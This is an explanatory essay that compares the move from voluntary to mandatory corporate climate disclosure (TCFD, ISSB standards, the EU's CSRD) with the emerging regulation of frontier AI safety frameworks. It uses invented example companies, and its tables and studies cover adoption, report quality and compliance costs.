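# From voluntary climate disclosure to mandatory reporting, and whether AI safety frameworks can follow the same path

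## What is being compared, and what would it mean for AI to follow the climate path?

In corporate climate reporting, companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks that climate change poses to their business. At first companies did this by choice. In 2017 an international group, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), issued voluntary recommendations on what to report. In 2023 a new standard-setter, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), turned them into a global standard, and around the same time the European Union, California and other governments made reporting mandatory. Legislators have since cut back some of those laws, and courts have blocked others.

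Since 2023, several developers of the most capable AI systems have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. This practice looks similar to voluntary climate disclosure, though it is newer. No law required the early frameworks, but California, New York and Illinois now have statutes on the subject, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. How useful the climate comparison is for understanding AI law depends on what the two fields share, and a few concepts, most of them from the climate field, make that easier to judge.

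### A duty to publish

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or file specified information, without a duty to reach any particular level of performance. Under such a mandate, an invented washing machine maker called Norrby would have to publish its emissions every year. It could double them without breaking the law, as long as it published the doubled figure. A performance standard would instead set a legal cap on emissions per machine. A carbon tax would let Norrby choose how much to emit and charge it for each tonne. A licensing system would require Norrby to get a regulator's approval for its plans before opening a factory.

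The EU's reporting rules are explicit about this limit. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2025), a draft from the body that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, states that the standards "do not mandate behaviour" beyond reporting itself. The Commission adopted a version the next year as *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). According to its opening memorandum, a company may report a climate plan whose targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, as long as it discloses the mismatch.

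Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* that governments increasingly compel disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical, as with calorie counts on American menus. Climate policy fits this pattern. In *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures*, Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021) call a direct price on emissions the first-best policy, but say it was too low almost everywhere. The average carbon price at the time was $3 per tonne, while studies suggested that at least $40 to $80 was necessary. The paper describes getting firms and investors to act on better information as the second-best strategy.

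California's AI policy took a comparable turn. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that went well beyond disclosure, and in the same month asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill but devotes much of its space to transparency, under the motto "trust but verify".

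The reasons for choosing disclosure were only partly the same, though. A legislature that wanted to tax carbon knew what to tax. Bommasani and colleagues say the field still lacks a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so a legislature that wanted a performance standard for AI would have had trouble choosing the number. They recommend policies that generate evidence for later policies. On that view, AI disclosure is partly a way to find out what a sensible rule would be, a purpose disclosure never had to serve for carbon dioxide.

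### What a company has to report

No company can report everything, so every reporting regime needs a test for what to include, which accountants call materiality. According to IAS Plus' summary of the ISSB's general standard, *IFRS S1 — General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information*, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's primary users, who are investors, lenders and other creditors. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2025) therefore covers only risks and opportunities that could affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital, an approach known as financial materiality.

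Suppose one of Norrby's factories stands on a flood plain. A flood would stop production and raise insurance costs, so investors want to know about the risk, and Norrby has to report it. Suppose also that wastewater from the other factory kills fish in a river, but nobody fines Norrby or stops buying its machines because of it. Under financial materiality alone, Norrby doesn't have to report the damage to the river.

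Under double materiality, a company must report serious harm to people or the environment even if that harm doesn't affect the company's own value. Effects on its value are also enough to make a topic reportable. EFRAG has companies judge existing harm by its scale, its scope and how hard it is to undo, and possible future harm by its severity and likelihood. Harm to others can also become financially material over time, for example if the government starts fining factories for dead fish. The EU cut its standards heavily in 2026, but EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) lists double materiality among the principles the EU kept.

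In both climate reporting systems, the company itself decides what is material, which leaves it a good deal of discretion. The US state laws on AI concern catastrophic risk, which the statutes define by numbers of deaths or amounts of damage. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. The AI laws therefore start from the harm a company could do to others rather than from the risks to the company itself, although a catastrophe would certainly hurt the developer's shareholders too.

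The GHG Protocol, a standard-setter founded by two non-profit organisations, provides a second set of categories, for emissions. Its *Scope 3 Standard* divides a company's greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, which for Norrby are its gas-fired enamelling furnaces and diesel lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity and steam. Scope 3 covers everything else in the value chain, including emissions from making the steel Norrby buys, flying its sales staff, generating the power customers use to run its machines for years after purchase, and scrapping those machines.

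If Norrby's emissions were 20,000 tonnes for Scope 1, 30,000 for Scope 2 and 950,000 for Scope 3, a law that covered only Scopes 1 and 2 would capture 5% of the total. It would also reward some changes that don't reduce emissions. If Norrby sold its lorries and hired a haulage firm to drive the same routes, its Scope 1 figure would fall and its Scope 3 figure would rise, but total emissions would stay the same. Yet Scope 3 is the hardest to measure because other people hold the data, and the GHG Protocol's main corporate standard has let companies choose whether to report it. The rules are still changing. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) would merge the separate documents on the scopes into one standard.

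### Frontier models and their safety frameworks

Bommasani and colleagues start from foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a threshold that a lawyer can check. They place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

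The everyday and legal meanings will diverge. The most capable models are always a small group, but more models will exceed a fixed computing threshold as computing gets cheaper, and a very capable model may one day need less computing than the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to plan to replace the metric as well as update the number.

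A frontier safety framework is mostly a set of if-then commitments. For example, a hypothetical developer called Quill might set a capability threshold that a model crosses if it can break into a realistic copy of a company's computer network without human help, on a task that would take a skilled security professional a week. If a new model crosses that threshold, Quill will not release it until two safeguards are in place. Quill will offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and it will store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where no single employee can copy them.

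Quill chose that threshold and designed the test, and its own staff decide whether the model passed. Norrby has some freedom in its accounts, but a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity at every company, and AI risk has no such unit. If a law required Quill only to publish a framework, Quill could comply while setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. A law can also hold a developer to whatever it has published, as California's SB 53 does. That goes beyond disclosure but falls short of a performance standard, because the company writes its own requirements.

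### The path in five steps

The climate history suggests a sequence:

1. A voluntary template. Somebody sets out what a good report contains, and companies use it if they like. The TCFD's recommendations did this for climate.
2. A common standard, with shared definitions, so that a reader can lay two companies' reports side by side. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that created the TCFD, says on its standards page, FSB (2023), that the ISSB's climate standard integrates the TCFD's recommendations.
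3. A legal duty to report.
4. Independent checking. In climate reporting this is called assurance, and it comes in a lighter and a stricter form.
5. Enforcement or binding standards. A government can punish companies that file late or falsely, or it can go on to regulate the conduct that the reports describe. A country could have strict penalties for false emissions figures and no limit on emissions at all.

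Checking and enforcement matter because a duty to report does not by itself produce informative reports. The accounting scholars Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz reviewed the research on corporate social responsibility reporting, which includes climate reporting. In their summary, ECGI's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, they warn that companies can fill a required report with boilerplate unless the standard demands specific metrics, and that standards do little if managers' incentives don't change. They think a combination of private assurance and public enforcement is most likely to work in securities markets.

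A field that has taken one step may not take the next, and it may also move backward. In 2026 the EU reduced the number of companies under its reporting duty. Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026) describes a voluntary standard for companies outside the mandate, so some firms that the law once covered have gone from the third step back to the first. Following the climate path could therefore mean that AI reaches audited, enforceable duties, but it could equally mean that governments pass ambitious AI laws and then scale them back.

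### How publishing could change conduct

A disclosure mandate does not require companies to change their conduct, so it can only affect conduct indirectly. In the ECGI summary, the main explanations for such an effect are stakeholder pressure, comparison with peers and better governance, which includes closer monitoring of managers by owners. A narrower form of better governance, which also matters for AI, is that managers pay attention to what they have to measure.

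Disclosure puts pressure on a company only if readers care about the information and have something to withhold. A campaign group might read Norrby's report and call for a boycott, or a pension fund might sell its shares. Investors have less reason to apply pressure than it may seem, because without a carbon tax Norrby's emissions cost its shareholders nothing. Armour and colleagues point to two exceptions: index funds, which own shares across the whole market and so lose when one company damages the rest, and funds whose clients may accept lower returns in exchange for lower emissions. According to a research summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, NTU (2025), the effect of a mandate depends on how accessible the information is and how much pressure the public can exert, and the evidence for such policies is still fairly thin. Disclosure often fails before readers can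 apply any pressure. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen transparency policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

Comparison with peers can lead companies to cut emissions even if the public never reads the reports. If Norrby's managers read that a rival emits half as much per machine, they may be embarrassed, or they may learn that lower emissions are possible and ask their engineers how to achieve them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) studies the US programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions. It finds that emissions fell 7.9% after the data became public and attributes the fall to this kind of benchmarking.

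A mandate may also reduce emissions by making companies measure them. Perhaps nobody at Norrby had added up the emissions from shipping before the mandate. Now someone has to, the total goes to the board, and a director asks why it is so high. This is plausible, but in the factories covered by the same study, measurement without publication seems not to have reduced emissions. The factories also appear to have acted partly out of concern about future legislation. If so, some of the apparent effect of disclosure is really the effect of a binding rule that companies expect to come later.

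Disclosure would affect Quill in similar ways. Customers and journalists could read its framework, rival developers could compare their thresholds with its thresholds, and a duty to report test results would at least ensure that someone ran the tests.

### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

| Year | Climate reporting | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | December: 195 governments agree the Paris Agreement; the Financial Stability Board sets up the TCFD | |
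| 2017 | June: the TCFD publishes its recommendations | |
| 2022 | December: the EU adopts its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) | |
| 2023 | June: the ISSB issues IFRS S1 and S2. July: the European Commission adopts the first EU reporting standards. October: California enacts two climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261 | September: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
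| 2024 | March: the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopts a climate disclosure rule | May: AI companies at the Seoul summit pledge to publish safety frameworks. September: California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| 2025 | March: the SEC stops defending its rule in court. November: a federal appeals court halts enforcement of SB 261 during an appeal | June: the California report on frontier AI policy appears. July: the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice appears. September: California enacts SB 53. December: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
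| 2026 | March: the EU's Omnibus I directive, which narrows the CSRD, enters into force. July: the European Commission adopts shorter reporting standards | January: SB 53 takes effect. August: the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models begin. During the year: Illinois enacts its own frontier AI statute |

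## How did voluntary climate recommendations become a global reporting standard?

The TCFD grew out of a request made in April 2015, when the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to look into how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities to keep the financial system stable, and it has no power over emissions.

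The FSB (2015) proposed a task force run by industry, modelled on a group it had set up in 2012 to recommend how banks should report their risks. A month later, at the Paris climate conference, FSB chair Mark Carney announced the task force, to be led by Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP and a former mayor of New York. The FSB said in its announcement (2015) that members would come from companies that write risk reports and from companies that use them.

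The FSB's job largely explains why it chose investors, lenders and insurers as the audience. A bank that lends to Norrby, the invented washing machine maker, for ten years would want to know that one of its factories stands on a flood plain. If many banks and insurers misjudge such risks at once, their losses can threaten the whole financial system. The FSB asked the task force to consider physical risks such as floods, transition risks such as a new carbon tax, and liability risks such as lawsuits over climate damage. The FSB (2016) believed the private sector could not understand these risks without disclosure.

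The choice also appealed politically because it offered an alternative to a carbon price, which, Armour and colleagues note, policymakers considered infeasible. Investors who understand Norrby's exposure will pay less for its shares and tend to move their money to less exposed companies. But writing for investors also committed the TCFD to financial materiality, which leaves out harms such as Norrby's dead fish.

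### The eleven disclosures

The task force, which by then had 32 members, published its final *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* in June 2017. It recommended eleven disclosures under four headings, called pillars.

| Pillar | What a company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. How the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities<br>2. What management does to assess and manage them |
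| Strategy | 3. The risks and opportunities it sees over the short, medium and long term<br>4. Their effect on its business, strategy and financial planning<br>5. How well its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less |
| Risk management | 6. How it identifies and assesses climate-related risks<br>7. How it manages them<br>8. How this fits into its general risk management |
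| Metrics and targets | 9. The metrics it uses to assess climate-related risks and opportunities<br>10. Its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions and, if appropriate, its Scope 3 emissions<br>11. Its targets, and its performance against them |

Some of these disclosures are much easier to make than others. Norrby could make the first by naming a board committee and stating how often it meets. For the fourth, it would have to tell investors how climate change might affect its profits, which is harder to work out and more awkward to publish. Under the strategy pillar, the TCFD also asked companies to disclose the effects on their business only "where such information is material", according to the text reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *TCFD Recommendations*. A company that doesn't want to disclose this information can therefore decide that it isn't material.

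The fifth disclosure relies on scenario analysis, in which a company works through several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. Suppose Norrby considers two. In the first, governments hold warming below 2°C by charging $100 for every tonne of carbon dioxide. Norrby's own 20,000 tonnes would cost it $2 million a year, and its electricity supplier would probably pass on most of the $3 million charge for another 30,000 tonnes. In the second, governments do little, warming reaches 3°C, and the factory on the flood plain has to close for six weeks every few years. Norrby would then explain whether its current plans, such as replacing its gas furnaces with electric ones, make sense in both futures.

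According to the TCFD Knowledge Hub, a website of guidance on the recommendations, companies were asked only to include "a 2°C or lower scenario". They chose the other assumptions themselves, including the carbon price. A competitor with identical factories could assume a lower price, such as $30 per tonne, and report much less risk, which would make the two disclosures hard to compare.

### How many companies followed the recommendations

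Companies quickly expressed support for the recommendations. By October 2023, more than 4,800 organisations had endorsed them. Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures* (2023) reports that these included 97 of the world's 100 largest companies.

Actual reporting lagged well behind. In the last of its regular status reports, the TCFD (2023) found that 58% of companies had made at least five of the eleven disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had made all eleven, and the research firm Verdantix (2023) noted that this share was unchanged from the year before.

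Morrison (2023), in *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update*, describes a sample of 1,365 companies that had reported in all three years. Nine in ten made at least one disclosure, and the average company made 5.3, or 4.6 in North America. Companies most often disclosed their metrics (71%) and least often the resilience of their strategy under different scenarios, which had also been the least common disclosure in earlier years. Of the companies worth more than $12.3 billion, 85% disclosed climate targets, compared with 48% of those worth less than $3.2 billion.

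The rise from 18% to 58% is impressive, but the TCFD checked whether a company had made a given disclosure, so a thin paragraph could count as much as a detailed one. Some governments had also begun to require TCFD reporting by 2022, so not all of the increase was voluntary. According to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*, the disclosures were four times as likely to appear in sustainability and annual reports as in financial filings, where a false statement usually carries more legal risk.

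The intended readers were not satisfied either. In a 2022 TCFD survey, asset managers, who invest other people's money, and asset owners, such as pension funds, both said their biggest difficulty in climate reporting was too little information from the companies they invested in. Asset managers most often cited public companies (62%), and asset owners most often cited private investments (84%).

### What supporters disclosed and what they left out

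A company can follow a reporting template by moving old sentences under new headings. To find out how much information was new, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold built ClimateBERT, a version of the language model BERT that recognises climate-related text. They trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences on climate risk and over 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. ClimateBERT could sort the climate-related text in a report into the four TCFD pillars.

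They ran it on six years of annual reports, up to 2020, from more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD. Some of the reports predated the recommendations and served as a baseline. They measured how much of each report dealt with the TCFD's topics. Between the launch in 2017 and 2020, that share rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase came from governance and risk management, the two pillars that a company can satisfy by describing its procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need to estimate losses.

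The published paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), concludes that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk and that companies chose to disclose the information that mattered least to investors. It contrasts its figure of 1.9 points with the TCFD's estimate of a 6-point increase, but the two figures measure different things. One new sentence can turn a "no" into a "yes" in the TCFD's count while barely changing the share of a 200-page report that is devoted to climate disclosure.

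The study also applied ClimateBERT only to annual reports, so it would have missed an emissions table in a separate sustainability report. Its sample contained only TCFD supporters, so it can't show whether they would have disclosed even less without the TCFD. The data stop in 2020, before the jump reported in the TCFD's last status report. *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on banks that had endorsed the recommendations and found a more positive trend, with climate disclosures growing strongly after the launch. It too found marked gaps between topics. The evidence for selective reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the TCFD changed almost nothing.

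*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, a follow-up, used a newer version of ClimateBERT to analyze 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. It suggests that direct pressure from investors may have been missing. Companies in initiatives that applied this pressure engaged in less cheap talk, but voluntary disclosure frameworks did not have this effect. More cheap talk was also correlated with faster growth in emissions, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

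Armour and colleagues offer an explanation for the gaps. When Norrby publishes its climate risks, investors also learn something about other washing machine makers, but Norrby gets no reward for that. Competitors might use the details against it. If the market underestimates climate risk, Norrby's managers would also risk lowering its share price. Armour and colleagues concluded that governments should make climate disclosure mandatory. Bingler and colleagues reached the same conclusion and pointed to France, where large financial institutions have had to report on climate risk since 2016. French companies disclosed more overall than companies elsewhere, and far more on strategy and metrics. But France is only one country, and it may well differ from the others in more than its reporting law.

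### From recommendations to law

The UK and New Zealand were among the first countries to turn the recommendations into legal duties. From 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) required companies with a premium listing in London to follow the recommendations or explain why they had not ("comply or explain"). The FCA's rulebook defines *TCFD Recommendations and Recommended Disclosures* by referring to the four recommendations and eleven disclosures in the TCFD's final report. New Zealand passed a law in 2021 and had its national standard-setter write a climate standard around the same four recommendations. Large listed companies and financial institutions with more than NZ$1 billion in assets have had to use it since 2023.

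If every country had continued like this, companies would have faced dozens of slightly different versions of the TCFD recommendations. The recommendations were also hard to audit, because "describe the impact" doesn't specify how much description is enough. And the TCFD was a temporary group, with no staff or procedure for maintaining a standard over decades.

The IFRS Foundation is a non-profit organisation whose accounting standards most countries require or allow listed companies to use. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, it announced a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), to write sustainability standards alongside its accounting board. The foundation then absorbed two older voluntary standard-setters: the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which had written separate metrics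 for each industry.

In June 2023 the ISSB issued IFRS S1, on sustainability reporting in general, and IFRS S2, on climate. ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* reports that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, then called on its members to build the standards into their own rules. The FSB declared the standards the culmination of the TCFD's work. The TCFD disbanded in October 2023 after its last status report, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring companies' progress. The TCFD left the ISSB a list of unfinished work, which included guidance on measuring Scope 3 emissions and on scenario analysis for particular industries.

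### What IFRS S2 added

IFRS S2 keeps the TCFD's four pillars, and a company that already followed all eleven recommendations would recognise most of it. The ISSB's main change was to ask for more specific disclosures. Some of this detail was already in the TCFD's guidance, but companies could ignore guidance more easily than a standard.

- **Scope 3 emissions.** The TCFD asked for these "if appropriate". IFRS S2 requires them whenever they are material. The text in the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to IFRS S2* (2025) also obliges companies to say which of the GHG Protocol's fifteen Scope 3 categories their figure includes. Norrby could have reported 50,000 tonnes under the TCFD and decided that the other 950,000 were not appropriate, but under IFRS S2 that would be very hard to defend.
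- **Financed emissions.** Banks, insurers and asset managers must give extra information about the emissions of the companies they lend to or invest in.
- **Targets and plans.** A company with a climate target has to disclose whether a third party has validated it and how far it relies on buying carbon credits, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. If the company has a transition plan, it must explain the assumptions behind it.
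- **Scenario analysis.** The ISSB dropped the reference to 2°C. Companies must disclose which scenarios they used and whether any of them matches the latest international climate agreement.
- **Industry metrics.** Companies must disclose metrics that are typical of their industry, and must consider the SASB's lists when they choose them.

IFRS S1 also requires companies, after a first-year exemption, to publish their sustainability information together with their financial statements. This fairly directly addresses the habit of keeping climate information out of financial filings.

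### Who has adopted the standards

The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them, and the number of adopters depends on what counts as adoption. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) reports that 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards on a voluntary or mandatory basis by 22 July 2026, and that 11 more planned to. S&P Global (2026) had counted only 21 adopters at the start of the year. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026), also from July, lists 25, excluding the EU and the United States, which have written their own rules. Only four of those 25 adopted the standards in 2026, so the jump in S&P Global's figures is probably due partly to how it counts.

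Most jurisdictions that have decided how to use the standards aim to adopt them fully. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025) published profiles of 17 such jurisdictions. Fourteen, including Chile and Nigeria, aimed for full adoption, two aimed to adopt only the climate requirements, and one planned to incorporate the standards in part. Sixteen other jurisdictions had not finished deciding.

Several countries have altered the ISSB's text. According to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026), Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate metrics, and China made the largest change by choosing double materiality. Jordan requires only the climate-related parts for now. Other countries ask for more than the ISSB does. According to S&P Global, Japan asks companies to break down Scope 3 emissions across all fifteen categories. Mexico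 requires companies to have an outside party check their reports.

Countries that fully adopt the standards also differ widely in how many companies they require to report. Deloitte classes Peru as having adopted the ISSB's standards without a local version, but Peru's mandate applies only to large companies that no sector regulator supervises, so listed companies, banks, insurers and pension funds don't have to use them. Bangladesh's mandate covers only banks and finance companies. Bolivia's is supposed to cover every business from 2027, which seems ambitious.

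The EU has its own standards under the CSRD, which overlap heavily with the ISSB's on climate. California's SB 261 requires companies to follow the TCFD recommendations or a successor such as IFRS S2.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, an international accountancy body, estimates that adopters in the Asia-Pacific region alone account for about 47% of world GDP (Umesh, 2026, *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*). That figure includes China, which has issued standards but has not set a date for making them compulsory. The association also found that many companies still treat the reports as a compliance exercise, and that their finance departments don't consistently use the data to assess risks. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, warned that adopting a standard is different from decarbonising quickly.

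### Reliefs and retreats since 2025

Companies ran into practical problems when they started to apply IFRS S2, and in December 2025 the ISSB relaxed some of the standard's emissions requirements. The four changes take effect for reporting periods from January 2027, although companies may use them earlier (IFRS Foundation, 2025).

The most significant change concerns the Scope 3 category for investments. A bank may now limit its figure to financed emissions, meaning those linked to its loans and investments. If it helps an oil company sell bonds to other investors, it can leave out the emissions associated with that service. Financial companies also have more choice in how they sort financed emissions by industry. The other two changes help companies whose governments prescribe different methods. A subsidiary that is legally required to measure its emissions another way can do so while the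 rest of the group follows the GHG Protocol. Companies may also use older values for converting methane and other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent if a local authority requires it.

These are modest concessions. Norrby would hardly notice them, and the ISSB's vice-chair, Sue Lloyd, said they would not make the information significantly less useful to investors. Governments have made larger ones. Brazil was among the first to adopt the standards and had made reporting compulsory for listed companies from January 2026. In June 2026, before the first compulsory reports were due, its securities regulator switched to "comply or explain" to let companies weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs. A company that chooses to report must continue for three years and have its reports audited to the stricter level of assurance. When the UK issued its versions of the standards in February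 2026, it let voluntary reporters leave out Scope 3 emissions indefinitely. For listed companies, the FCA plans to phase in the new standards from 2028 on a "comply or explain" basis.

South Korea, by contrast, brought its reporting plan forward in July 2026 because conflict in the Middle East had disrupted energy prices. From 2028, listed companies with assets of at least 10 trillion won will have to report, down from a threshold of 30 trillion in the earlier plan. New Zealand now proposes to replace its own climate standard with one based on IFRS S2, partly because investors want to compare its companies with Australian ones.

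### Why the conversion worked

The TCFD's recommendations became a global standard even though only one company in 25 ever made all eleven recommended disclosures, so good voluntary reporting was evidently not a precondition. The stability of the disclosures probably mattered more. The TCFD updated its guidance over the years but left the eleven disclosures unchanged, so the FCA could refer to them in 2020 and the ISSB could build on them in 2023 without asking companies to start again. TriplePundit attributes much of the ISSB's success to building on existing frameworks.

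A stable template alone would not have been enough. The FSB noted the wide range of existing climate and sustainability disclosure schemes when it set up the task force in 2015, and none of them had become a global legal standard. The TCFD also had official sponsorship from beginning to end. The G20 asked for the work, the FSB created the group and requested its progress reports, and IOSCO, whose members regulate securities markets in some 130 jurisdictions, endorsed the resulting standards. Industry support also came early. The companies that had supplied the TCFD's members, and that were responsible for almost $20 trillion of assets, publicly backed its draft when it was published in December 2016.

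Investors already trusted the IFRS Foundation's accounting standards, and national regulators already had procedures for bringing them into law. That trust and those procedures would have been very hard to build from nothing. Some governments could even use the accounting standards to define who must follow the new reporting rules. Rwanda's mandate extends to entities that use them, and Zimbabwe's draft would cover state-owned enterprises that do. TriplePundit adds that governments could adopt the ISSB's standards without seeming to side with the EU or the US. A similar body for AI could copy the TCFD's template and perhaps find a sponsor, but it would also need a standard-setter with comparable standing in national law.

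## What did the EU's reporting directive require, and why was it cut back?

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 predates the TCFD. It required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on the environment, their workforce, human rights and corruption. Only about 2,000 companies met that definition, but some governments wrote stricter national laws, which brought the total to about 11,600. Both figures appear in a cost-benefit study that EFRAG (2025) commissioned from the consultancies Prometeia and Syntesia.

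The 2014 directive required companies to report before the EU had a common standard, and it let each company choose its own framework. When the European Commission proposed a replacement in 2021, it found that companies often left out information that investors and others considered important, and that readers had trouble comparing or trusting the reports. The legal duty alone had not prevented these faults, which were much the same as those in voluntary TCFD reports.

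### What the CSRD added

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of December 2022 set a common standard and applied it to about 49,000 companies, far more than before. It covered every company that met two of three conditions (250 employees, €40 million in turnover and €20 million in assets). It also covered small and medium-sized companies with listed shares, except the very smallest.

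They all had to use the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which EFRAG drafted and the Commission adopted in July 2023. Two of the standards are general, and the other ten cover one topic each: five on the environment, four on groups of people such as workers and customers, and one on business conduct. The standards consist of datapoints, single items of information such as a tonnage or the description of a policy.

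Companies use double materiality to decide which topics to report on. Norrby would have to cover climate change because of its factory on the flood plain, and pollution because of the dead fish. If it found no serious effects in either direction between it and local communities, for example, it could skip the standard on that topic. Even after this filtering, the average company had to report about 600 datapoints, according to an analysis that EFRAG's study cites.

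The CSRD also required digital tagging, which means attaching a machine-readable label to each figure so that software could compare Norrby's Scope 1 emissions with those of every other manufacturer in the EU. Four years later, companies still don't have to tag anything, because the EU has not adopted the set of labels. EFRAG was consulting on a draft until 11 November 2026, according to *Revised ESRS become law*, a notice from XBRL, the non-profit organisation behind the tagging format.

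Legislators planned to phase companies in by groups, known as waves. The first wave had about 2,000 companies and the third about 1,000, so nearly all the companies new to reporting were in the second. The table compares the original plan with the later changes. The "new thresholds" in the last column are more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

| Companies | First financial year, 2022 plan | After the 2025 delay | After the 2026 cuts |
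|---|---|---|---|
| First wave: listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 2024 | 2024 | No duty from 2027 unless above the new thresholds |
| Second wave: other large companies | 2025 | 2027 | 2027, if above the new thresholds |
| Third wave: listed small and medium-sized companies | 2026 | 2028 | No duty |
| Non-EU groups with large sales in the EU | 2028 | 2028 | 2028, with a higher sales threshold |

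Suppose Norrby is a listed EU company with 1,400 employees and a turnover of €300 million. It would have been in the first wave and published its first CSRD report in 2025.

### What the first reports looked like

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) covers 656 of the reports for the 2024 financial year, which EFRAG collected up to 20 April 2025. Since the reports had no tags, EFRAG extracted most of the data with generative AI and checked the results by hand for 50 reports per question.

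The reports averaged 115 pages, and the longest had about 440. The number of topics that a company considered material explained only about 4% of the variation in length, and company size explained about 3%. Southern European companies wrote much longer reports than Nordic ones, and EFRAG suspects that companies matched the length of their financial statements or of their peers' reports.

The standards made the reports comparable by topic, but much less so in the details. Nearly all companies (98%) found climate change material, and they arranged their reports under the same main headings. But among the 55% that said they had a transition plan for cutting emissions, the plans did not all contain the same elements. In the 50 reports that EFRAG read by hand, about 70% of companies had Scope 1 and 2 targets in line with 1.5°C, but only about 40% of those extended the target to Scope 3. A target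 covering only Scopes 1 and 2 would leave out 95% of Norrby's emissions.

Companies also consulted a fairly narrow group when they decided what was material. Almost all (97%) asked people inside the company, mainly employees, and about 70% asked customers. Only 30% asked the communities around them, even though the materiality test is supposed to capture harm to outsiders.

Some first-wave companies had no legal duty to use the new standards. An EU directive binds companies only once their country has written it into national law, and several countries, including Germany and Spain, had not done so by the end of 2024. *Uncovering the Red Tape* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, examined 1,000 listed first-wave companies and found that 721 used the ESRS. Their reports averaged 110 pages, compared with 27 for the rest.

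In Portugal, the Netherlands and Austria, at least 87% of the companies in BDO's sample used the ESRS even though no national law required it. BDO takes this as a sign that companies value a common framework. Another likely reason is that these companies had spent two years preparing for a law they expected to arrive on time. EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026) reports that many companies in countries without such a law were still reporting voluntarily a year later.

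EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 reports for the 2025 financial year, the second year of reporting. The share of companies with a transition plan rose to 69%, according to BDO's *EFRAG publishes 2026 ESRS reporting benchmark report* (2026), but part of the increase may be because the two years' samples contain different companies.

### What the reports cost

Prometeia's *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Amended European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS)* (2025) drew on 32 interviews and 170 survey responses, including 68 companies from the first wave. For a company with fewer than 10,000 employees, the first report cost about €287,000 and each later report would cost about €202,000. For larger companies the figures were €1.97 million and €1.37 million, and about half of the first-year cost went on the outside check of the report.

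These figures understate the cost of the full standards, because most companies used temporary exemptions. Prometeia estimates that the yearly cost would be about 21% higher without them. Companies found it hardest to understand what the standards required. Nearly nine in ten rated the overall effort as high or very high, and none rated it as low.

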